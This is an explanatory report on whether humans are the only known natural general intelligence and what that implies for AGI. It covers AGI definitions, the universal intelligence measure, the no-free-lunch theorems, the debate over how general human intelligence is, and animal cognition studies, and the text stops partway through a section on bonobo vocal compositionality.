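# Humans as the only known natural case of general intelligence, and what that case says about artificial general intelligence

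## The claim and the terms it uses

Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a bee does not build dams and a beaver cannot learn to build a hive. Humans can learn to do both by watching. They have also smelted iron, proved theorems and walked on the Moon, although none of their ancestors had to survive in a vacuum. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, two early writers on advanced AI, makes this comparison and likens the AI programs of its day to the bee and the beaver. For example, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not play checkers.

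Observations like these underlie the claim, common in writing on AI, that humans are the only known natural case of general intelligence. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, call humans "the only existing example of general intelligence" and base a test for machines on the tests psychologists give people. Other writers use the human case to argue about whether anyone can build a generally intelligent machine, how much computing it would take, and how soon it might arrive.

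The claim packs together three statements that can be true or false separately:

- Humans have general intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, deny this. On their account people are specialists who cannot perceive their own blind spots.
- No other natural system that anyone knows of has it. A living ape or crow could turn out to be a counterexample, and so could an extinct relative of *Homo sapiens* or life on another planet. The word "natural" sets machines aside, which matters because Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue that current AI systems already qualify.
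- The human case is informative about machines. Someone could grant that humans alone have general intelligence and still think that the history of primate brains is a poor guide to what engineers can do with chips.

If Goldfeder and colleagues are right that human intelligence is not general, the brain is still a physical object that can do law, plumbing and particle physics, and a forecaster would still want to know what its existence implies for machines. If crows, which are only distantly related to humans, turned out to have general intelligence too, humans would no longer be the only case. But the argument that machines can have it would probably get stronger, because the trait would have evolved twice independently.

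### General intelligence, human level and AGI

General intelligence is the capacity to learn and solve problems across many unrelated domains, including domains that neither evolution nor a designer prepared the learner for. The last condition matters most, because an animal may do many different things, such as navigate, store food and recognise rivals, using a separate inherited ability for each. The Moon landing is better evidence of generality than a long list of instincts, because evolution did not prepare humans for spaceflight.

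Psychologists also use "general intelligence" to mean the statistical factor *g*. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and *g* is the common factor that researchers extract from those correlations. It describes differences among humans, whereas this report is about a property that nearly all humans share and that seems to separate them from chimpanzees. Just as research on why some people run faster than others would not explain why people walk on two legs, *g* gives only indirect evidence about what makes human learning so broad.

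The definition also allows for degrees. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call it debatable whether human intelligence is truly general, since people find some cognitive tasks much easier than others. But they are confident that human intelligence applies far more widely than that of animals outside the human family. Most arguments about AI depend only on this weaker claim.

Human-level intelligence is performance that matches that of humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. This standard depends on which humans are used for comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would instead compare machines with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. Both would be given the same tasks, and the results would show what percentage of the sample a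 machine outperforms in each of ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. A machine could outperform the median person in all ten faculties and still be well below the best people in each.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a more basic objection, which is that "performs at the level of a human" has no precise reference point because there is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to combine different abilities and no fixed limit on time or resources. This seems correct as an objection to mathematical definitions. It matters less when comparing humans with other animals, because the gap in science and engineering is so wide that any sensible choice of tasks would show it. The vagueness becomes a problem when a machine is close to human level, ahead on some tasks and behind on others.

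A human-level system need not be human-like. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) uses "human-like" for thinking by processes comparable to human ones, and points out that a system could reach human level by quite different means. So even if the human case shows that some level of ability is attainable, it doesn't show that a machine must work like a brain to attain it.

Generality and level of skill need separate names because a person or machine can have much of one and little of the other. A ten-year-old can learn a second language, a card game and how to repair a bicycle without being an expert in any of them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at multiplication but can't learn anything. Chen and colleagues make the same point when they count children, average adults and Einstein as all having general intelligence, at different levels and with different profiles.

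Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a version of this claim in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published. He was an undergraduate when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and Kasparov's brain impressed him more than the machine did, because Kasparov could compete with a supercomputer at chess and also speak five languages, engage in politics and drive a car.

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris and colleagues (2023) placed performance and generality on separate axes of a grid. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with humans, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen threshold. Humans have both, but nobody knows whether the two must occur together. There might be minds that learn more widely than a chimpanzee but are weaker than any healthy adult human, and evolution may not have left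 one alive to study. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom denies that a machine needs "general" intelligence to match human performance, and that he takes no position on what structure of abilities would be enough.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general intelligence, and most people who use the term also mean that it performs at or above human level. Both meanings go back to the term's origins. Burnell and colleagues trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wrote of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently came up with the same phrase in 2001 as a title for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. That book defined AGI as systems that solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones they did not know about when they were built. Unlike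 Gubrud's definition, which sets a human standard, the passage that Burnell and colleagues quote from the book does not mention humans.

Later definitions of AGI still differ. Hassabis told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that AGI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists several alternatives, including one by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar that requires a machine to beat the smartest humans at every human cognitive skill. Goldfeder and colleagues sort the definitions partly by whether the machine must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. A newborn baby would meet the learning requirement for most human tasks, even though it can do almost none of them yet.

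Several critics have objected to switching between these meanings. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) objects that researchers treat "AGI" and "human-level AI" as interchangeable when nobody has justified equating them. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to Chen and colleagues, criticizes them for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same. Switching meanings affects arguments from the human case. The fact that humans learn widely concerns generality, so a forecast that machines will soon outperform professionals, which concerns level, needs further premises.

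### Four dates

The arguments from evolution lean on a few dates, all of them approximate:

| Event | Years ago | Share of the history of life since then |
|---|---|---|
| Life begins | about 4 billion | 100% |
| First animals | about 600 million | 15% |
| Human and chimpanzee lineages split | about 6 million | 0.15% |
| *Homo sapiens* appears | about 300,000 | 0.0075% |

Life therefore existed for some 3.4 billion years before there were any animals, and the human line has been separate for less than a fifth of one percent of the history of life. A reader who starts at the top of the table sees a very long wait, but the last step, from an ape that did no mathematics to one that does, looks very quick.

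### Two lessons and four questions

People have drawn opposite lessons about AI from this history. Some argue that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or understanding, so engineers, who do have foresight, should be able to produce something comparable. Others argue that natural selection acted on an immense number of organisms over about four billion years and produced such an intelligence only once, so the trait may be extraordinarily hard to get.

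These lessons mostly concern different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. For example, something can be both possible and very rare. There are at least four such questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

- Possibility: can a machine have general intelligence at all?
- Difficulty: how likely is a search to find a design that works? The search might be natural selection or a research programme, and what is hard for one could be easy for the other. Engineers can set a goal, borrow parts from unrelated designs and study the brain itself. Natural selection can do none of this.
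- Cost: how much computation does it take? This has two parts that may differ enormously, the cost of running a finished mind and the cost of finding the design for it. A human brain runs on roughly the power of a dim light bulb, but it took the whole history of life to arrive at one.
- Speed: once machines reach some given level, say that of a chimpanzee, how quickly will they get to human level and beyond it?

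The claim that evolution "shows AGI is feasible" could mean that AGI is possible, that a design for it is easy to find, that the design is affordable to run, or that it can be improved quickly. A design might be easy to find but very expensive to run, or it might take a century to find and then improve within months. The evidence that AGI is possible is much better than the evidence for the other three.

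The reason lies in what a single case can do. Take the statement that no physical system can do mathematics. It is about every physical system there is, so one mathematician made of ordinary atoms is enough to make it false, and a thousand more would not make it any falser. (Whether a machine counts as the right kind of physical system is a further question, but a narrower one.)

A frequency is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Humans are the one known success, but their case does not determine what counts as an attempt. If an attempt is a planet with life on it, the record so far is one success in one attempt, or 100%. If an attempt is an animal species, the record is one success among millions, which is close to zero. Species are also poor candidates for separate attempts, because they share ancestors and live on the same planet as the species that succeeded first.

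Counting each planet with life as one attempt does not help much. Let *p* be the chance that such a planet ever produces general intelligence. Earth's success would be unsurprising if *p* were one half, and only mildly surprising if *p* were one in twenty. A single success on a planet picked at random would therefore count strongly only against very small values of *p*. But Earth was not picked at random, because anyone who asks the question already lives on a planet that produced general intelligence. This observation selection effect may remove even that modest evidence. Estimating how hard it is for general intelligence to evolve therefore requires evidence beyond the existence of humans, such as how often simpler kinds of intelligence have evolved or when the main steps towards humans took place.

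## Whether human intelligence is general

Counting humans as a success assumes that they have general intelligence, which several AI researchers deny. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about how many kinds of problem a mind must handle to count as general. The strictest standard, which has been written as a formula, requires a mind to handle all of them.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

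Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed existing definitions into one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then made this precise. An agent acts, and its environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number for how well the agent is doing. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

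- π is the agent, which could be a program or a person pressing keys.
- μ is one environment. A game of chess is an environment, and so is a game of guessing how coins will land.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A typical random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself.
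- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 30.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, since infinitely many environments cannot have equal shares of a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 next.

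AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by simplicity and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general. Humans and all other physical systems score below this maximum.

There are some reasons to think a human would score badly even by ordinary standards. Much of the brain specialises in processing signals from human sense organs, whereas these environments may provide only bare symbols. Some would also require more memory than people have, despite being very simple to describe. A programmer could write in a few lines an environment that rewards the agent for repeating whatever it did 500 steps earlier, and few people would ever spot the rule. Legg and Hutter wondered whether a human's score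 might be "not that high" compared with some machine learning algorithms.

But they added that this is difficult to know without experiments, and there are reasons to expect a respectable score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that performance in simple environments almost completely determines the result, and people are good at finding many simple patterns. It also points out that the choice of reference computer affects which environments count as simple, and therefore the score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The formula therefore gives good grounds for saying that humans are not universally intelligent, but much weaker grounds for comparing them with existing machines.

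### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

A different piece of mathematics seems to rule out general intelligence altogether. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered search algorithms that look for good solutions among a finite set of candidates. A problem is a function *f* that assigns one of finitely many values to every candidate. The algorithm tests candidates one at a time, never testing the same one twice, and uses the values found so far to choose the next. For any two such algorithms *a* and *b*, any number of tests *m* and any sequence of values *y*,

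Σ P(y | f, m, a) = Σ P(y | f, m, b), summed over every possible function f, each counted once.

Here P is the probability that the algorithm finds exactly that sequence of values. The two sums are equal for every sequence, so *a* and *b* have the same average performance on any measure that depends only on the values found. A sophisticated search method therefore does no better on average than trying candidates at random.

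A related theorem covers learning from examples. Suppose a learner sees nine mushrooms labelled edible or poisonous and must classify a tenth. Each labelling in which the tenth is edible has a counterpart that is the same for the first nine but makes the tenth poisonous. If both labellings count equally, the nine examples carry no information about the tenth, and every learner is right half the time.

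The argument from the No Free Lunch theorems depends on counting all problems equally. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert himself warns against reading the theorems as advocating that assumption, which he treats as a mathematical tool. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption absurd for real situations because the world is "massively structured". For example, mushrooms that look alike usually have similar effects.

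*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) quantifies the difference between random and real data. At most one random string of bits in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself, so a learner given random data almost always has no pattern to find. Real data, however, are highly compressible. Goldblum and colleagues also took tables of data on subjects such as clicks and airline delays, rearranged them as images and fed them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The networks generalised well even though the tables had no spatial structure. Data from different domains seem to share enough structure for one learner to do well on many of them, provided it prefers simple patterns.

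*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some algorithms outperform others on average if simpler problems get more weight. However, the algorithms with the best guarantees are computable only in the limit.

The no-free-lunch theorem still shows that a learner needs assumptions, and that assumptions that help in one kind of world would hurt in another. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the theorem against any definition of AGI that claims true generality, including Legg and Hutter's. But as Legg and Hutter had already pointed out to an earlier critic, the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because it doesn't weight environments equally.

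Goldfeder and colleagues also make the objection in terms of resources, arguing that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This version doesn't require all tasks to be weighted equally, but it does assume that effort spent on one task does little for the others, which is often false. Learning to read, for example, helps with law, cookery and chemistry. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help each other, but note that training on several tasks can also make a system worse at some of them. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much performance a system loses by taking on more tasks.

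### The case against human generality

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of the co-authors of that paper, has argued for years that human intelligence only looks general. The paper's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People call humans general for one of two reasons. Either an ordinary educated adult can do many things, or humans can train themselves for any task, from medicine to plumbing.
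2. Evolution shaped human abilities for survival in the physical world. This would explain Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers find walking hard and chess easy, while people find the reverse.
3. Outside the range that mattered for survival, humans perform badly. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but programs that play far better are not particularly hard to write.
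4. People overlook this because they define generality by what humans can do and then hold humans up as the model of generality.

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that humans are specialists with an impressive ability to adapt, within the range of tasks that they evolved to address.

Carlsen's losses to computers are evidence about his skill at chess, whereas generality concerns what he could learn. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, notes that nobody is born knowing chess. A strong human player must have learned it with abilities that could have been used to learn many other skills, while a chess program's strength is evidence mainly of its programmers' intelligence. A better example for Goldfeder and colleagues would be a task that can be learned but that people cannot learn at all.

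The charge of circularity is harder to answer. If humans count as general because they can do everything on a list of tasks, and that list was drawn from human jobs, schools and hobbies, then any species would count as general by a list of its own activities. This objection defeats the claim that humans can learn anything, but not the more modest claim that they learn in many domains evolution never prepared them for. A few clear examples are enough to support that claim, however incomplete the list.

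In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, a later version of *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2021) argues that human intelligence is not general, because a general agent must be able to learn anything that another agent can learn, and some agents can learn things that no human can. His examples are programs that estimate a person's face from a recording of their voice, recover passwords from the sound of typing, and predict age and smoking status from images of the retina. He thinks that no one could learn to do these things efficiently without a computer.

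He also quotes a thought experiment by LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut one of an infant's optic nerves and inserted a device that permanently scrambled the order of its fibres. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The visual cortex has mostly local connections, which suit input where neighbouring fibres carry neighbouring parts of the picture. Nobody has tried this, but it illustrates well how an assumption that helps with normal input would hurt when the input is scrambled.

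Yampolskiy's conclusion follows from his premises, and his second premise is very plausible, but his first sets too strict a standard for generality. By that standard, a machine that could learn everything except one obscure skill would not be general if some other machine could learn that skill. This makes "general" mean nearly the same as "universal", which is not what most people mean when they call humans general.

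Yampolskiy accepts the demanding definition and infers that AGI would be the same thing as superintelligence. He then says that this settles, "from definitions", the debate about how quickly machines will go from human level to far beyond it. This does not follow, because deciding which machines to call AGI does not determine how many years it will take to get from a machine that matches people to one that meets the definition.

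He also suggests that an AI could escape the no-free-lunch theorem by choosing among many algorithms. Wolpert's 2020 paper gives a reason to doubt this, because even cross-validation, the standard method of choosing an algorithm by testing the candidates on held-out data, needs some assumption about which problems will come up.

### General or universal

LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", arguing that the term is used to mean human-level intelligence and that humans are specialised. In December 2025, Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

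Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in whatever it is learning about, but his claim was about what the system could learn in principle. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation that any computer can. Hassabis holds that human brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, so they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also drew the opposite conclusion from the chess example. He was impressed that humans had invented chess, and the rest of modern civilisation up to the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

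Goldfeder and colleagues replied that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. Even if it is, they argue, real people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can deal with only an "infinitesimal fraction" of all possible functions.

Hassabis's point about hunter-gatherers inventing aircraft is better evidence that human intelligence is general than his point about Turing machines. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can carry out any program step by step, as a Turing machine can, but learning requires finding the right program, which is much harder than following it. A home computer from the 1980s with unlimited memory would also be a Turing machine, and nobody would call it generally intelligent.

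The "infinitesimal fraction" comes from counting every possible function equally, as in the no-free-lunch theorem. For example, a rule might answer yes or no for each combination of 100 on-off switches. If the rule has no pattern, storing it takes a table of about 10³⁰ entries, far more than all the computers on Earth could hold. Almost all such rules have no pattern, so any machine that anyone could build, including the adaptable AI that Goldfeder and colleagues recommend as a goal, would also cover an infinitesimal fraction of them. The comparison shows that humans are finite, which Hassabis had conceded.

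### Generality as a matter of degree

Six years before this exchange, Chollet took a position between the two. He treats general intelligence as a spectrum. A system's place on it depends on the scope of tasks considered, how hard it is to generalise to them, and how efficiently the system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills. On this view, "Are humans general?" is an incomplete question, like asking whether a person is tall without giving a comparison.

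He compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well tend to swim and climb well too, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness. The human body evolved for a few activities in a few places, yet people can also play basketball and climb Everest. But even the fittest person could not survive unprotected on Venus or in most of the universe.

Chollet sees similar limits in human thinking. People usually cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads. They can fit shapes together well in two dimensions, less well in three and not at all in four. On a map with a few towns, they can find a route through all of them that is close to the shortest possible. When asked to find the *longest* route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining town. The two tasks are almost the same in form, but only finding short routes resembles something that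 natural selection would have favored.

Goldfeder and colleagues call it a contradiction to say that human intelligence is general in a limited sense. It seems no more contradictory than calling an elephant large. They say their own proposal is closest to Chollet's, which also emphasises how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The two proposals differ over whether to call this generality and whether to measure machines against humans. Chollet recommends measuring them against humans because no one can yet assess intelligence beyond the tasks that matter to people.

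Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI uses a well-educated adult as its standard. The basis for this is practical, since humans are the only example from which to identify the abilities a general intelligence needs. Goldfeder and colleagues reject this approach as unnecessarily narrow, and as inconsistent because they think human cognition isn't general.

The narrowness of human intelligence only partly limits its use as a standard for machines. Chollet says that intelligence tests include only tasks humans can do, because a test that every human failed would be useless for comparing people. A machine that passed such a test would show that it matches humans across the abilities tested. The test could not measure the machine's abilities in domains where humans have none, or establish that the human set of abilities is the only way to be general.

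### Modern mathematics as a test

Linear algebra is a test case for Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that people adapt only within the range of tasks they evolved for. Chollet mentions it as an ability beyond those that guided human evolution. It is only a few centuries old, so natural selection has had no time to build an ability for it, and being good at it gave our ancestors no reproductive advantage.

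Linear algebra also gets people past one of the limits on Chollet's list. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, but a student can write each of its corners as a list of four numbers and calculate with those. In a square with sides of length 1, the distance between opposite corners is √(1 + 1), or about 1.41. In a cube it is √(1 + 1 + 1), or about 1.73. In four dimensions it is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 2, and the same method works in a thousand dimensions.

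Sceptics reply that mathematicians may be reusing older abilities, such as those for language and finding one's way around. This is likely, but reusing old abilities in a domain they did not evolve for is much of what general intelligence means. Sceptics also argue that people know only the mathematics they were able to discover, which doesn't show how much is out of reach. Yampolskiy quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who pointed out that dogs can smell odours that humans cannot and suggested that there may be thoughts humans cannot think. This seems right, so no one can say what share of all possible mathematics humans could learn.

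Very few people discover new theorems, and those who do rely on notation, books and earlier mathematicians. With paper, a patient schoolchild can multiply two ten-digit numbers by working out 100 single-digit products and adding them up. Chollet accepts that tools and cooperation make humans more general, but he thinks the gain is incremental and falls well short of universality. The human example is therefore partly one of many brains working together over centuries, and an isolated person would be a much less impressive example of general intelligence.

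Mathematics is therefore good evidence of general intelligence in humans, but it gives no support to the idea that they could learn everything.

### What this changes for forecasts

Humans invented agriculture, vaccines and nuclear weapons. If humans are specialists, then a specialised system can build a technological civilisation, and machines could transform the world without being general. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that AI need not be general to be "groundbreaking and powerful". Yampolskiy argues that an AI would be dangerous if it surpassed humans in just a few strategic domains.

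Whether human intelligence is general affects what kind of AI progress to expect. Chollet points out that if the brain implemented a universal learning method, copying the brain might be the shortest route to AI, and the field would have a single problem to solve. A forecaster could then expect many abilities to arrive close together once someone solved it. If human intelligence is instead a broad collection of abilities suited to human problems, machines may acquire the same abilities in a different order and years apart. Separate forecasts for, say, scientific research, management and household repairs would then be more useful than a single date for "AGI".

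Researchers also disagree about whether broad or narrow systems will perform better. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to do better, and think that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. Goldblum and colleagues describe a trend in the other direction, with one type of neural network, the transformer, taking over vision and language tasks that once needed separate methods. The two claims are partly compatible, since engineers can train separate specialists with the same architecture. But if broad training keeps improving performance on narrow tasks, machines may become general because general systems perform better, even if no one sets out to copy humans.

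## Whether humans are the only natural case

Humans learn in many domains that evolution never prepared them for, and other animals may do the same to a lesser degree. Some animal behaviour looks more intelligent than it is. A digging wasp measures a hole before putting a larva and some prey inside, but if someone interrupts it partway, it has to start again from the beginning. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) give this example in *The evolution of general intelligence*, and their null hypothesis is that animal minds contain only fixed routines of this kind. If that were true of every species but ours, humans would be the only natural case. Burkart and colleagues think recent studies of rodents and primates count against this hypothesis.

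### The g factor in other animals

Much of their evidence comes from looking for *g* in other animals. Psychologists extract this common factor from the correlations between people's test scores, calculating it to account for as much of the variation in scores as possible. In humans it typically explains about 40% of the variance, and narrower abilities and the peculiarities of individual tests account for the rest.

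A simple case shows how this percentage relates to the correlations. If *k* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, the first principal component, a common estimate of *g* in animal studies, explains this share of the variance:

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If ten tests all correlated with each other at one third, a single factor could account for (1 + 3)/10, or 40%, of the total variation in scores. It could account for 10% even if the tests were unrelated, because one factor can always account for at least as much variation as a single test contributes.

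Researchers have given batteries of tests to rats, mice, monkeys, chimpanzees, dogs and birds. A typical mouse battery includes telling odours apart, learning to fear a signal and finding the way through a water maze. These are some of the results in Burkart and colleagues' review:

| Animals | Number tested | Tasks | Variance that the general factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 241 | 5 | 38% |
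| Rhesus macaques | 30 | 6 | 48% |
| Border collies | 68 | 6 | 17% |
| New Zealand robins | 16 | 6 | 34% |
| Bowerbirds | 11 | 6 | 44% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, because the studies used different statistical methods. The evidence from mice is the strongest. Many experiments have repeated the basic finding, and some have tested whether bolder or fitter mice just did better at everything. One team took 21 extra measurements from 43 mice, including balance, swimming speed and reactions to stress. Fear, general activity and physical ability did not explain *g*, although mice with a high *g* explored more. In another experiment, drugs that reduced anxiety made mice explore more but did not improve their scores.

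The results for chimpanzees conflict. A study of 99 chimpanzees found a general factor (*g*), estimated that genes account for about half of the variation in it, and got stable results from 86 of the animals two years later. An earlier analysis of 106 chimpanzees found two factors and no *g*, but it also found no *g* in young children, so its result for chimpanzees proves little. *A Modular Mind?* also found no general factor in pooled data from 99 individuals of seven primate species. Burkart and colleagues suspect that noise in individual scores hid it.

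Researchers can also compare whole species. Across 62 primate species, a single factor explained 65% of the variance in published records of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and extracting hidden food. Species with larger brains tended to score higher on this factor.

The main weakness of the studies within species is their small samples. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, notes that similar studies typically test fewer than 20 animals. In one of those studies, 12 of the 15 correlations between tasks were below 0.25. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations and found an average of 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. They consider this relatively weak support for general intelligence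 in animals.

Such weak correlations can produce high percentages. By the formula above, with six tests and an average correlation of 0.185, the first factor would explain 32% of the variance. That is close to the human 40%, even though a score on one of these tests would predict only about 3% of the variation on another. In a sample of eleven birds, chance correlations would push the percentage up further.

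*"Birdbrains" should not be ignored in studying the evolution of g* (2017), a commentary on the review, argues that Burkart and colleagues rely too heavily on mammals. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* describes most bird species tested so far as similar to mice and humans. Song sparrows were an exception because they showed two factors instead of one, possibly because their scores were unreliable from year to year.

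### Why a g factor is not breadth

Even a well-established *g* does not show how many kinds of problem a species can solve. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) point out in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* that *g* describes a population and does not measure how general any individual is. Mice have a *g*, although they cannot practise medicine or write novels. A thousand people with identical abilities might each be able to do both, yet the group would have no *g* because there would be no differences in ability to explain.

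A general factor can also appear without any general ability behind it. In a commentary on the review, Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch predict that most animal species will have a *g* whether or not they have domain-general intelligence. They reason that random changes to a complex system usually make it worse. A mutation that affects several mental abilities at once will tend to harm all of them, so animals with more of these mutations will do worse on all kinds of tasks, even if a separate mechanism handles each one.

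*General cognitive performance declines with female age* raises the more mundane possibility that several tests draw on the same mechanism. If most tasks in a battery require a bird to associate a colour with food, good associative learners will do well on most of them. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* calls the common factor it found in dogs "only a statistical construct" that still needs validation. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, say the same of general intelligence as a whole.

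Ruben Arslan and colleagues also pointed out in their commentary that the review contained no species in which an adequate study had looked for *g* and failed to find it. Without such a case, it was possible that every brain produces *g*. Aellen and colleagues later tested cleaner fish, which have elaborate social behaviour, and found no *g*, as they reported in *No Evidence for General Intelligence in a Fish*. So having a brain is probably not enough to produce *g*, but its cause in mammals is still uncertain.

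Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose a way to measure the generality of an individual. Each task has a difficulty *h*, which might be the number of items one has to hold in memory, and ψ(h) is the proportion of tasks at that difficulty that the individual solves. Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, over all difficulties from zero upwards.

Generality depends on how steeply the curve falls. An animal that solves every task up to difficulty 3 and none beyond it has a capability of 3 and the greatest possible generality. Another animal might solve half of all tasks up to difficulty 6, succeeding in half the domains and failing in the others. Its capability is also 3, but its generality is lower because it is a specialist.

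On this measure, a mouse could in principle be as general as a human but less capable. Humans would then stand out for solving difficult problems in many domains, since generality alone would not be unusual. Existing animal tests cover too narrow a range of tasks to establish whether any mouse comes close to human generality.

Skills that animals must have learned would be better evidence of breadth. Burkart and colleagues recommend comparing genetically similar populations for this reason. Chimpanzees from tool-using communities automatically see a stick as a potential tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities do not, so an inherited instinct cannot explain the difference.

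### Degree or kind

Charles Darwin thought that human minds differ from those of other animals in degree and not in kind. The neuroscientists Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke took a similar view in their 2005 review, *Evolution of the Brain and Intelligence*. They found precursors in other animals for every higher human ability they considered, even language and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others know or want. They argued that humans combine and enhance abilities that other primates have.

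Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli disagreed in their 2008 paper *Darwin's Mistake*. They accept that animals learn flexibly and notice visible relations between things. But they think only humans can reason about a relation separately from the things that have it. For example, people can see that a password is to an email account as a key is to a lock, even though the objects look nothing alike and are similar only in the roles they play.

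Relational matching is a standard test of a simple form of this ability. An animal sees two circles and must then choose between a pair of squares and a triangle next to a star. The squares are correct because they are the same shape as each other, as the circles are. Baboons learned a version of this with arrays of many icons but did much worse as the number of icons fell. Penn and colleagues propose that the baboons were responding to how varied the whole display looked.

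Hooded crows did better in a 2015 study by Anna Smirnova and colleagues. After training only on matching identical items, the crows correctly matched pairs that shared a relation but no shapes. This narrows the gap that Penn and colleagues described, though "same" and "different" are among the simplest relations. A crow that can match pairs of squares may still be unable to understand an analogy like the one between a password and a key.

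Roth and Dicke can be right about precursors while Penn and colleagues are right that something important changed in humans. Feathers kept dinosaurs warm before any dinosaur could fly, so flight had a precursor and was still a big change. For counting cases, the disagreement that matters is whether reasoning about abstract relations is necessary for general intelligence. If it is, and if only humans do it well, then there is one living case. If the differences are all matters of degree, the number depends on where one sets the threshold for general intelligence.

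### Recent experiments with apes

Two studies from 2025 make it harder to separate humans from other animals. The first concerns compositionality, the combining of meaningful units into larger ones. *Bonobo vocal communication and the evolution of compositionality* (Berthet, 2025) illustrates the trivial and nontrivial kinds with the phrases "blond dancer" and "bad dancer". A blond dancer is blond and is a dancer, so the meaning of the phrase is the sum of its parts. A bad dancer need not be bad at anything except dancing, because "bad" modifies "dancer". Several researchers had suggested that animals lack this nontrivial kind.

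In *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) looked for both trivial and nontrivial compositionality in the calls of wild bonobos. Berthet made 400 hours of recordings in the Democratic Republic of Congo, as Zimmer (2025) reported in the New York Times. The team then adapted a method from linguistics that estimates a word's meaning from the contexts in which people use it. They noted what was happening around each call and compared the contexts of each combination with those of its parts. They found four compositional combinations, three of them nontrivial.

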